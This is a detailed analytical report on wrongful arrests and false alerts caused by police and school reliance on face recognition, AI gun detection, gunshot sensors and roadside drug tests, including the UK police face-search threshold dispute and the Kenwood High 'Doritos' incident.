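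The passport study tested whether people could find the right face, but not how they judge faces after seeing the software's answer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin studied this in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020). They asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike two faces were. Some first saw a label saying that a computer or another person had judged the faces to belong to the same person, or to different people. The label moved their ratings by a full step on the scale.

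The labels changed how alike two faces had to look before the volunteers called them a match, but not how well the volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. A "same person" label therefore leads people to accept more correct matches and more wrong ones. The effect was the same whether the volunteers thought the label came from a computer or a person, although they trusted people's face recognition less.

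These volunteers had nothing at stake, and their labels did not include a percentage, but the result helps explain the investigator's phone call. He compared Dillon's mugshot with the footage after receiving the "93% match", and his certainty added little to the software's result. An agency could have a second person compare the faces without knowing which candidate the software ranked first or how high the score was. The software would bias that person less, but their judgement would still be unreliable if the picture was poor.

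### The other known wrongful arrests

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put Dillon among 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after police relied on a false face recognition result. News4JAX reports that his lawyers put the number at more than two dozen, but their complaint gives 15. The ACLU does not seem to have published a later count.

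At least two more cases that are not on its list have come to light, bringing the total to at least 17. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky for cheque fraud in 2024. Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office wrongly pursued a 38-year-old man.

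Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, was held longer than Dillon. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained the warrant. She spent six months in jail, and in September 2026 she sued Fargo and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that the police treated the match as probable cause without looking for other evidence, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026).

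Kimberlee Williams's case shows how information about a face recognition result can be lost as the result is passed on. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect in a series of Maryland bank frauds to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one county that face recognition software had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation.

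Nobody had told officers in those two counties that software was involved, so they could not have allowed for a software error. The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked similar. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office also continued to use percentages. It ran a search in a car theft case and described Jalil Richardson as an "85% match", according to Dillon's lawyers. Its only further step was a photo lineup. Richardson had been at work in Charlotte, about 400 miles away. He spent nearly three months in jail in 2026 and lost his job and his home. He called the experience "devastating" in Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. The "93%" may have helped persuade people that Dillon was guilty, but the lower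 figure in Richardson's case evidently did not make them hesitate.

In an earlier Jacksonville case, detectives investigating a $50 sale of crack cocaine in 2015 had a poor photograph of the seller, and an analyst ran it through FACES. This time the software did give its candidate, Willie Lynch, a low confidence rating. According to the complaint, the analyst nevertheless sent the officers Lynch's photograph and criminal history and said he was probably the seller. The detectives reportedly did not receive the rating, and they later conceded that they had not received the other candidates' photographs either. The analyst testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked.

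Lynch stood trial and has always maintained that FACES was wrong, but nobody has shown that it was, so he is not on the ACLU's list. The low rating in his case is the kind of warning that designers might add to a tool, but it did not help the detectives because only the analyst saw it.

### What the count cannot show

The ACLU's count has grown quickly, from seven cases in 2024 to 15. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025), a summary of a Washington Post report, gave eight in January 2025. The 15 arrests are spread fairly evenly, with one to three in each year from 2019 to 2026, and much of the growth comes from older cases that took time to become public. Police arrested Williams in June 2021, for example, but her case became public in April 2026. The number for recent years is therefore likely to rise even if police have improved.

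The count also comes without a total number of searches, so it does not give a rate. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the first version of Dillon's complaint, or about 96,000 a year. If one in 10,000 of those searches led to a wrongful arrest, Florida would have nearly ten such arrests a year. Only four Florida cases are publicly known, including the one that Payne reported. The true rate could be much lower, or most cases may never become public, and the published figures don't show which.

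The count probably misses some errors, because police often do not have to disclose that they used face recognition. Williams's lawyers say that the Maryland police concealed it from the court. Someone who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence, or who goes home after a day in jail, may never learn that face recognition led police to them. The count also omits searches that helped police find the right person. To estimate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest, agencies would have to record every search, the candidates they forwarded, the arrests that followed and how each case ended.

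### "Investigative lead only"

Police agencies often respond to such cases by citing a written rule that a face recognition result is only a lead. Since 2022, the Jacksonville Beach police policy had described FACES results as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on the agency's own determination of identity. Ann Liebschutz, a government affairs specialist, told News4JAX that due care in obtaining a warrant could eliminate such mistakes. She would probably be right about most of these mistakes if officers always followed the rule and looked for independent evidence.

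The known cases show that officers do not always follow the rule that face recognition is only a source of leads. In Kentucky, according to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police also had this rule, yet a detective allegedly relied on nothing else. A federal judge has let that suit proceed. Both rules were in policy documents, and an officer can easily forget a policy while reading an email that contains a name. Dillon's lawyers believe the message in his case contained no warning, so his case cannot show what such a warning would have achieved.

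The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in 2020 is a better test. Kashmir Hill reported in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) that the Michigan State Police had put the warning on the result itself, stating in bold capitals that the document was not a positive identification and did not give probable cause for an arrest. Detroit detectives then showed a photo lineup to a security contractor, who picked Williams, and they obtained a warrant. The warning was prominent and correct, but it did not prevent the arrest.

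These cases show that a warning is not enough, but they don't show that it has no effect, because officers who read a warning and dropped a weak lead do not appear in lawsuits or the news. A fair test would give officers the same candidates with and without the warning and compare what they did next. The NASA-funded flight experiments suggest that any effect may be modest, since students who knew that their computer aid could fail still followed it when accurate gauges contradicted it.

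The failures may have happened partly because the warning covers what the result is not but includes no instructions on what to do. The Jacksonville Beach policy did not define corroboration. As Dillon's lawyers point out, an officer who organised a lineup could reasonably believe that he had made the agency's own determination of identity. Detroit and Indiana have since ruled out arrests based only on a face recognition result and a photo lineup, a specific limit that officers can follow without understanding similarity scores.

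The message that comes with a result could be equally specific. In Dillon's case, it might have read, "The picture is poor. Forty people resemble the man in it, and he may not be one of them. Before showing anyone a photograph, find evidence that a candidate was in Jacksonville Beach on November 2." The investigator would not need the similarity score, which he had no way to interpret. The agency should still keep the score and the full candidate list so that a defence lawyer can see how many other people the software listed and how closely they matched.

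## Britain's police image database and the threshold for returning a match

If face recognition software returned nothing when a match was weak, some investigators would never receive a misleading name. British police chiefs raised the threshold for returning a match in their national face search in autumn 2024, after tests showed that the search made more mistakes with women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They reversed the change the following month because forces were getting fewer leads.

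### How the search works

The Police National Database (PND) holds about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. Police keep some even when they never charge the person. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests, forces run about 25,000 face searches a month. An officer submits a picture, such as a still from a security camera, and software from the German company Cognitec gives each custody photograph a similarity score, which, like Dillon's 93%, is not a probability.

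Two settings, the maximum number of candidates and the threshold, determine what the officer gets back. Without a threshold, every search returns a full list, even if the culprit is not in the database. A threshold makes the software return an empty list when no photograph scores high enough, so raising it makes any candidates it does return more informative.

### Testing the software on 401 volunteers

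The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the version of the software that the PND uses. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 Metropolitan Police custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The database also held a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in the other 3,914, where anyone the software returned was the wrong person. The false positive rate is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned someone.

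| Threshold | Right person found | False positive rate, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. It was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. The difference between Black and white women is much too large to put down to chance, but the rate for white women is too small to support a precise ratio, such as the almost 100 times reported in the news. The standard error of that rate is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that all the errors among white women came from one volunteer.

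The ratio is also a poor guide to choosing a threshold. At a threshold of 0.70, the false positive rate was 71.6% for Black women and 14.9% for white women. The ratio is only about 5, but the gap is 57 percentage points, up from 10. An agency that lowered its threshold could report a smaller ratio while many more searches for Black women returned false positives.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the software then missed more of the people who were in the database. It failed to return the right person in 13% of searches for Black volunteers, 9% for white volunteers and 2% for Asian volunteers.

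These differences change how likely a result is to include the right person, but the officer sees a "possible match" in every case. Suppose that half the people police search for have a photograph in the database. At a threshold of 0.70, the right person would be among the candidates in 87% of the searches that returned someone for a white woman, but in only 58% of those for a Black woman. At 0.80, the figures would be 99.9% and 91%.

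The real error rates probably differ from those in the test. The PND is about 100 times as large as the test database, which makes false matches more likely. The test found no false matches at a threshold of 0.90, but the true rate could still be about one in 1,300 searches, which could rise to roughly 8% in the PND.

The PND also presumably holds far more white men than any other group, because police arrest more of them. False candidates usually belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so a white man's picture has many more look-alikes in the PND than in the test. The gap between groups may therefore be smaller in real use. Nobody seems to have published a measurement on the PND itself.

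### The threshold goes up and comes down

The best account of the dispute is Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which draws on documents they obtained from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), the body that coordinates the forces. The NPCC learned of the test results in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. It acknowledged in the documents that this greatly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 more searches each month would have returned no match.

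Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" had "returned results of limited benefit", and the NPCC reversed its decision the next month. The Home Office did not publish the test results until December 2025, more than a year later. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) shows that even Britain's data protection regulator had learned of the bias only the week before.

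The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, but there are two clues. First, the Home Office wrote that the police setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database, which in the test required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. Second, CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, summarised a November 2026 report by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, in *Facial recognition technology* (2026). According to that summary, 74% of the 291,341 searches of stored images that police ran in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. That would be very surprising if police were using the stricter threshold, which produced a rate of 14%.

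### Were the lost leads any good?

The case for the lower threshold is that each empty result may mean police have missed a burglar or rapist who will offend again. Police also see the software as only the first step, because trained people then reject the wrong faces it suggests, so a false candidate should take up a few minutes of an officer's time. The search also helps identify missing and dead people, and a wrong suggestion in those cases does little harm.

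Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raises the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept bias. He added that false matches waste police time. The civil rights group Liberty (2025) objected that police had kept using a system they knew was biased.

How much the lost leads matter depends on how many were correct. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7% of the correct matches. If the same held in real searches, correct matches would account for at most 4 points of the 42-point fall, so nearly all the lost leads would have been false.

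But real searches probably behave differently. The volunteers' faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas a security camera still may be blurred or show a face from the side. A correct match then gets a lower score. The National Physical Laboratory notes that police may have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their pictures. So the forces could be right that the stricter setting removed many good leads.

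The NPCC could have settled this fairly easily by taking old cases in which other evidence, such as DNA, later confirmed the culprit's identity, and counting how many of the correct matches scored below the new threshold. Wilding and Boffey do not report any such check. Without one, the fall from 56% to 14% shows only that officers got fewer names.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

Hampshire police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton on 8 January 2026 (date from Doughty Street Chambers, *Automated facial recognition software*). Thames Valley Police had requested the arrest after a face search matched him with footage of the suspect in a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city about 100 miles away that he had never visited. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that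 he offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but the officers took him into custody and held him for almost ten hours.

Choudhury said the man in the footage looked about 18 and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. He said the officers who came to interview him told him they knew from comparing the pictures that he wasn't the suspect. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. His solicitor, Gould, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the photograph was more than four years old at the time of the burglary. Police have now taken a second photograph of him, and he fears it will lead to more false matches.

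According to the Home Office, a trained operator compares the faces and an investigating officer then reviews the match. Investigators must also look for other evidence before they act. Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, on the grounds that it was "based on the investigating officers' own visual assessment". The force mentioned no other evidence in its statement.

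That is a weak defence because, as in Dillon's case, a second look at two faces that the software has already paired adds little. If Choudhury's description of the footage is accurate, the two men did not look alike, and the officers probably saw a resemblance because the software had suggested one. The work meetings were the kind of independent evidence that the rules require investigators to look for.

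The force also admitted to Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but one case cannot show that it was. Gould cites the test's false positive rate of 5.3% for Asian men, but that rate applies to searches for Asian men who are not in the database. It does not measure the chance that the software will wrongly return a particular Asian man who is in it.

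A calculation by the National Physical Laboratory comes closer to Choudhury's situation. If police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests, Asian men would make up 27% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70, although they account for about 7% of arrests among the groups tested. White men would make up 29% of the wrong top candidates and account for 69% of the arrests. These figures come from the balanced test database, so the imbalance in the PND may be smaller.

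### Who pays for a low threshold

When the NPCC raised the threshold, officers noticed at once that their searches were returning no matches. The harm from a low threshold falls on people outside the police, and the police learn of it slowly. In November 2025, the NPCC still stated in its documents that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND face searches. But the elected police and crime commissioners who oversee forces said in a statement through their association, the APCC, that the absence of known harm was due to luck.

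Choudhury was arrested a month after that statement. When he complained, an officer replied that the case did not need to be raised "as part of wider organisational learning", because a strategic review of face recognition was already under way. The people who choose the threshold cannot learn from a mistake if it is recorded only in one force's complaints file.

A police force that judges the software by the leads it produces feels nearly all of the loss when the software withholds a match, but little of the harm when it returns a wrong one. So even if the force applied Chow's rule in good faith, it would tend to set the threshold too low.

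The inspectorate added to the pressure by telling forces to "fully exploit" face searches and to run one before closing any investigation that had a suitable picture, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Its November 2026 report, as summarised by CaraComp, found that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without checking them enough.

### New software and the same choice

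The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from IDEMIA. It planned operational tests for early 2026, but forces cannot start using the algorithm until next year, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November. In the meantime, the police have reissued their training and guidance. The PND's current software dates from 2020. Cognitec has released several updates since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. An upgrade might have reduced the errors sooner.

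The Home Office now calls the new algorithm "without bias". It earlier said, more carefully, that police can use the algorithm at settings where its performance does not differ significantly between groups. The old software also had a setting that produced no false positives for any group in the test. If the new algorithm returns too few names at its fairest setting, forces will have the same reason to ask for a lower threshold.

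The government also plans a law requiring independent tests for bias, a legal code of practice and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The government did not say in its November announcement who will set the threshold.

The watchdog would be a better choice than the NPCC, because nobody would judge it by the number of leads. It could set a maximum false positive rate for every group, measured on the PND with pictures as poor as those police submit. Police could then use any software and threshold that met the limit, and they could get more leads only by improving the software or the pictures. The pictures could be better. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* describes an official review that found a sizeable portion of Scottish custody photographs from 2019 to 2024 unusable for face recognition.

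A single high threshold would sometimes be too strict. In a murder case with no other leads, ruling out everyone on a long list of look-alikes may be worth the work. A supervisor could approve a second search at a lower threshold, and the software could label its results "look-alikes, most of them probably innocent". For an unidentified body, the threshold could be lower still.

Outsiders cannot judge any of these choices without records, and the inspectors found that police do not always log their searches. As well as the outcome of each case, a force should record:

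- the threshold, the quality of the picture and the reason for the search
- every candidate's score, or the fact that the list was empty
- who compared the faces, and whom they rejected
- the other evidence that investigators found before any arrest.

The watchdog could publish totals for each group and compare forces. It should also rerun a random sample of searches at higher and lower thresholds and follow up the results that change. That would show how many offenders a stricter setting misses and how many innocent people it keeps off the list. The police knew neither figure when they raised the threshold or when they lowered it again.

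## Automated gun alerts sent to police

The investigator in Robert Dillon's case had more than seven months to check a face match before he applied for a warrant. When software reports a gun, people have minutes to check it, and the officers who arrive may have only seconds to decide what to do. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on October 20, 2025, three officials reviewed a gun alert and cancelled it within two minutes. Police still arrived 17 minutes later and handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos.

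### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera footage for objects that look like guns. When an object scores above a threshold, the company's monitoring staff look at the picture before anyone in the school district receives it, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?* The district's safety staff then decide whether to call the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police, gives this timeline:

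- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: The district's director of school safety, a safety manager and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17: The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. It is after school hours, so the officer calls the local precinct.
- 7:23: The first officer arrives.

Early reports said that police had handcuffed one student, Taki Allen. He and three friends sued in November 2026, alleging that officers made all four kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, summarises their account. At least six police cars pulled up, and several of the eight officers had their guns drawn. After the search, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." A frightened teenager might well have run, and another officer thanked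 the boys for not doing so, saying it "would have been a real problem".

### The cancellation that the principal missed

In a late 2025 report, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. The liaison who helped cancel it also worked for the police. People in the police department therefore knew there was no gun, but the officers in the cars did not.

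The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the student's hand. She tried to reach the safety staff, and did not notice that the alert had been cancelled until after police told her they had cleared the grounds. The inspector concluded that enlarging the video on a phone could make someone overlook the text announcing the cancellation.

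The students allege that she sent the school's officer a screenshot. A screenshot does not change when someone cancels the alert, so its recipients could not have seen that it was out of date. A link to the alert would have been safer, as long as the word "cancelled" stayed on the picture when someone enlarged it.

The district says that principals receive these alerts only "for awareness". But a principal who sees what may be a gun outside her school will naturally want to call someone, and this principal had apparently failed to reach the people she was supposed to call. The timing made things worse because the school's officer could have walked over and looked during the school day, but in the evening had to pass the report to precinct police who had not seen the video.

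Sending each alert to so many people makes a slip like this much more likely. The district has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023. Suppose it sent 2,000, each to 15 people, and cancelled nearly all of them. That would create about 30,000 chances for someone to miss a cancellation. If just one in 10,000 led a recipient to miss the cancellation and call the police, the county would still have about three police responses to cancelled alerts.

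Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that the district had had no false positives. He was probably defining false positives narrowly, since he also described asking principals to identify flagged students, some of whom turned out to have toy weapons. Still, his arrangement seems better. The security team decides whether there is a threat, and the principal, who knows the students, helps identify them. Baltimore County pointed out that it has many more students, but that is a reason to hire more reviewers rather than send every alert to every principal.

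### What "confirmed by a person" means

Omnilert's reviewers had verified the alert before it reached the district. The company's spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, said they did so because the image "closely resembled a gun being held". He blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it, and said that most people would still see a gun. Allen, whom police showed the picture, said it looked like a bag of crisps. Omnilert has not released the picture, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders cannot judge which description is right.

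Omnilert's reviewers and the district's officials reached opposite conclusions within two minutes, so a message saying "confirmed by a person" would have been true at 7:04 but badly misleading. The message has to say who looked and what they decided.

According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, so they are not simply deferring to it, as people with automation bias would. But the remaining 4% are the objects that look most like guns to people as well as to software, and a second look at the same picture may not expose a mistake. A few more seconds of video, or a phone call to a coach standing nearby, would be a more independent check.

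Omnilert said it regretted the incident but that "the process functioned as intended" (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*). That fairly describes the first two minutes, when the software raised an alert and people rejected it, but not the next 17. The text messages that hid the cancellation were part of Omnilert's product.

The inspector general also said the system showed no bias, because it detects objects and does not consider race. Allen's grandfather disagreed. The inspector general's reason is weak, because face recognition software can make more mistakes with some racial groups even when race is not one of its inputs. The district could check for bias by counting false alerts for each racial group of students, including alerts it cancelled.

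### Ninety percent, or fewer than one in a hundred

According to the lawsuit, Omnilert's software gave a 90% probability that there was a gun. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. If the software flagged 10,000 objects, Omnilert's staff would forward about 400, and fewer than four of those would require a call to the police.

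The students' lawyers cite this figure as a false positive rate of more than 99%, but as Matthews points out, the inspector's finding was narrower. Some alerts showed replica weapons or other objects worth a closer look. Detecting a real gun on a police officer's belt would also be correct, but would need no response. The published figures therefore do not show how often the software was right about guns, or whether alerts marked 90% were more reliable than the rest. They do show that calling the police was rarely the right response to an alert that nobody in the district had reviewed.

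A dispatcher needs to know how often alerts are right at the stage of review that the current alert has reached. Suppose the district receives 1,000 alerts and validates ten, of which eight involve a dangerous weapon. Then 0.8% of all alerts are right in this sense, compared with 80% of validated ones. At Kenwood, the district had rejected the alert, but officers responded as if the district had validated it.

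Low figures can also make people stop paying attention, as the airport screeners did when most of their alarms were false. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School switched off a system called Wi-AI because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The school had agreed to help train the system, and training is a sensible stage to discover such a problem, provided the alerts do not go to the police.

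Making the software less sensitive would reduce false alerts but miss more guns. A student injured in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software was running but did not detect the gunman's pistol. The student's lawyers say the company did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting and distance limit the system. No court has ruled on these claims, but a dispatcher should not treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a school is safe.

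### A clarinet in Florida

On December 9, 2025, seven weeks after the Kenwood incident, a competing system, ZeroEyes, flagged a boy at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. He was wearing camouflage and holding a clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to the police report quoted in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025). According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025), the company's human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police. The school went into lockdown.

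An officer was searching classrooms when dispatchers said a closer look at the image showed that the rifle might have been a band instrument. Zalaznick's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* reproduces this part of the Washington Post's account. The officer later questioned the student, who said he had dressed as a military character from a Christmas film.

The dispatchers shared their doubt before they were certain. They told the officer who was about to meet the boy that the object "might have been a band instrument." This gave the officer a specific harmless object to look for, which is more useful in a corridor than a lower percentage. At Kenwood, the cancellation came earlier and was more definite, but it did not reach the responding officers.

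ZeroEyes defended its alert much as Omnilert had. Its co-founder said the boy resembled "a shooter about to do something bad", according to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database. He added that the company hires reviewers with military or police experience who are very good at identifying guns. That experience probably helps them tell a rifle from a toy, but someone who knew the boy might have recognised a costume and a clarinet more quickly.

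### When officers find no evidence of a shooting

Acoustic gunshot detectors leave police with much less to check than camera alerts at a school, where anyone can look at the picture again. These networks of microphones pick out bangs that sound like gunfire, estimate where they came from and alert the police. Auditors commonly measure the share of alerts for which officers found evidence of a shooting, such as cartridge cases, a victim or a witness. The vendors reply that missing evidence does not prove an alert false, because the shooter may have driven off, picked up the cases or used a revolver, which does not eject them.

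The vendors are right about that, so the auditors' figure is best read as a minimum. Suppose officers find evidence at 15 of 100 alerts. The true number of shootings could be 15 or much higher. A city could narrow the range by taking shootings it knows about from another source, such as video, and counting how often officers who went to the scene found evidence. If they found it half the time, about 30 of the 100 alerts would have been real. This assumes that evidence is as easy to find after the shootings behind the alerts as after the known ones, which may not be true.

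Counting every alert as correct until someone proves otherwise would greatly overstate the system's accuracy, because an officer who arrives at an empty street rarely finds out that the noise was a firework. A city that publishes an accuracy figure should therefore divide alerts into three groups: those with evidence of a shooting, those with evidence of another cause, and those that remain unexplained. Combining the unexplained alerts with either of the other groups would hide the main uncertainty.

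Even an alert known to be correct identifies only a sound and its location. It gives an officer little evidence about whether someone walking nearby fired a gun, so the message should not refer to a "suspect".

### What a dispatch message could carry

Baltimore County Police said the officers at Kenwood "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That is a partial defence of the officers, who could not review the video from their cars, but it does not excuse the department, which had most of the information the officers needed.

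| Useful information | What was known | What police say officers responded to |
|---|---|---|
| What the camera saw | A small object in a student's hand, near the hip | A "suspicious person with a weapon" |
| Who had checked it | Omnilert's reviewers saw a gun; three officials did not | Not mentioned |
| How often such alerts need police | Fewer than 1 in 100, as the inspector general later reported | Not mentioned |
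| Whether it was still active | Cancelled by 7:06 | Not mentioned |

As reported, the description given to officers called an object that looked like a gun "a weapon" and didn't mention the software. Recordings of the calls may show that the officers heard more than this. Similarly, detectives received a face recognition result for Kimberlee Williams as a report that a person had "recognized" her.

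Only the last line of the table would clearly have kept the police away. The message for an active alert might read, "At 7:04, school camera software flagged a possible handgun by the picnic tables. The school has not confirmed it. Few alerts at this stage need police. Look for the object from a distance before approaching anyone." The time matters because the object may no longer be in view. Allen told The Banner that he had put the empty bag in his pocket minutes before the police arrived, so the officers could not easily have compared it with the picture.

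The message gives police a reason to keep their distance and look, which is also safer for them if the gun is real. Police would reasonably object to assuming that there is no gun, since one real gun in 100 alerts can kill an officer or a child, but the message doesn't require that assumption.

The Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert* page, written by the students' lawyers, recommends recording cancellations automatically in the dispatch system and having dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone. Dispatchers at Kenwood had time for that check, since six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival. The page also recommends telling officers when a call began with an AI alert and requiring the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. The last rule needs an exception for witnesses with new information, because a teacher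 who can see a gun should call the police at once, even if the reviewers have cancelled the alert.

The district has announced more modest changes. It retrained administrators and police in November 2025 and told principals to take their concerns to the central safety office. It also agreed to adopt the inspector general's recommendations, which include reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. Switching to the app is probably the most useful of these, because everyone would see the alert in the same format. Staff were supposed to be trained before the system went live, but the inspector general could not verify that they were, because the district provided no attendance records.

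According to a summary of the complaint in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), Kenwood still uses the system. The students want a court to stop the county from using it until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. Before the court rules, the district could test its procedures by sending an alert marked as a test on an ordinary evening, canceling it two minutes later, and recording how long each recipient and the dispatch desk take to acknowledge the cancellation.

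## Roadside drug tests and DNA software: forensic results that come with a qualification

The officers at Kenwood High School never received the message that cancelled the alert, but police who test a powder at the roadside do get a warning. Manufacturers print on the test kits' packaging that a laboratory must confirm any result, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *False Positive*. The kits use chemicals, not software, but police have had them for about 50 years, so there is a long record of how enforcers treat results labelled presumptive. Software that interprets mixed DNA samples qualifies its results differently, with a number called a likelihood ratio, which is easy to misread.

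### Why lawful substances test positive

To run a roadside drug test, an officer drops a little of the substance into a pouch of chemicals and compares the colour that appears with a printed chart. The kits cost about $2 each, according to ProPublica's *Busted* (2016). The chemicals react with one part of the drug's molecule, so other substances with a similar part can produce the same colour. In the usual cocaine test, cocaine turns a pink liquid called cobalt thiocyanate blue. More than 80 other compounds do the same, including methadone, some acne medicines and several household cleaners, according to Reason's *Faulty Tests Create Fake Drug Crimes*.

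The chemist behind one widely used kit told ProPublica that he added other chemicals in the 1970s to reduce these errors. But *Guilty until Proven Innocent* (Miller, Heaton and Sturges, 2023), the most thorough study of the tests, reports that kits with a single chemical are still the norm. In September 2023, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office told officers to stop using one brand because medicines such as Benadryl could test positive for cocaine.

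Heat and sunlight can also spoil the chemicals, and officers may misjudge the colour. Some kits now come with a smartphone app that reads the colour. The app can confirm that the liquid is blue, but not that cocaine turned it blue, and a drug's name on a screen may look more certain than the colour itself. Handheld Raman spectrometers, which identify a substance by its molecular structure, are more selective. They can cost more than $20,000, although a study for the National Institute of Justice found their cost comparable to that of colour tests over time.

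### How many people the tests wrongly implicate

Miller and colleagues estimate that the tests falsely implicate about 28,800 people a year in the United States. Police agencies in their survey used colour tests in an average of 49.9% of drug arrests, which would be about 773,000 of the country's 1.55 million drug arrests a year. In laboratory records from seven sources, an average of 3.7% of suspected drugs contained no controlled substance, and they applied that share to the 773,000 arrests. The seven figures ranged from 1.3% to 6.6%, which would give about 10,000 to 51,000 people.

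The 3.7% covers everything police sent to the laboratories as suspected drugs, whether or not anyone had used a kit, and Miller and colleagues stress that it is not the kits' error rate. It also leaves out the many samples that never reached a laboratory because the defendant pleaded guilty first. Including samples that no one had tested with a kit probably makes the figure too high as an estimate of the kits' error rate, while leaving out the guilty-plea samples could make it too high or too low.

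The study, which a campaign group against the tests partly funded, is less careful elsewhere. It says 773,000 people "will be arrested based on field drug tests". But 60% of the agencies that use the tests said officers typically run them after the arrest and before charging. In those places, a false positive is more likely to keep an innocent person in jail than to cause the arrest. The study also assumes that 90% of these wrongful cases end in a conviction, which nobody has measured.

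Local audits found much higher figures. In Savannah, Georgia, the laboratory found no drug in 6 of 39 samples that had tested positive, or 15%. In Massachusetts prisons, 32% of positive results for synthetic cannabinoids were wrong over 21 months, and 38% in one year. These percentages are shares of the positive results, so they correspond to positive predictive values of 85%, 68% and 62%. Reports usually call them false positive rates, but calculating a false positive rate would require a count of all the harmless samples that officers tested.

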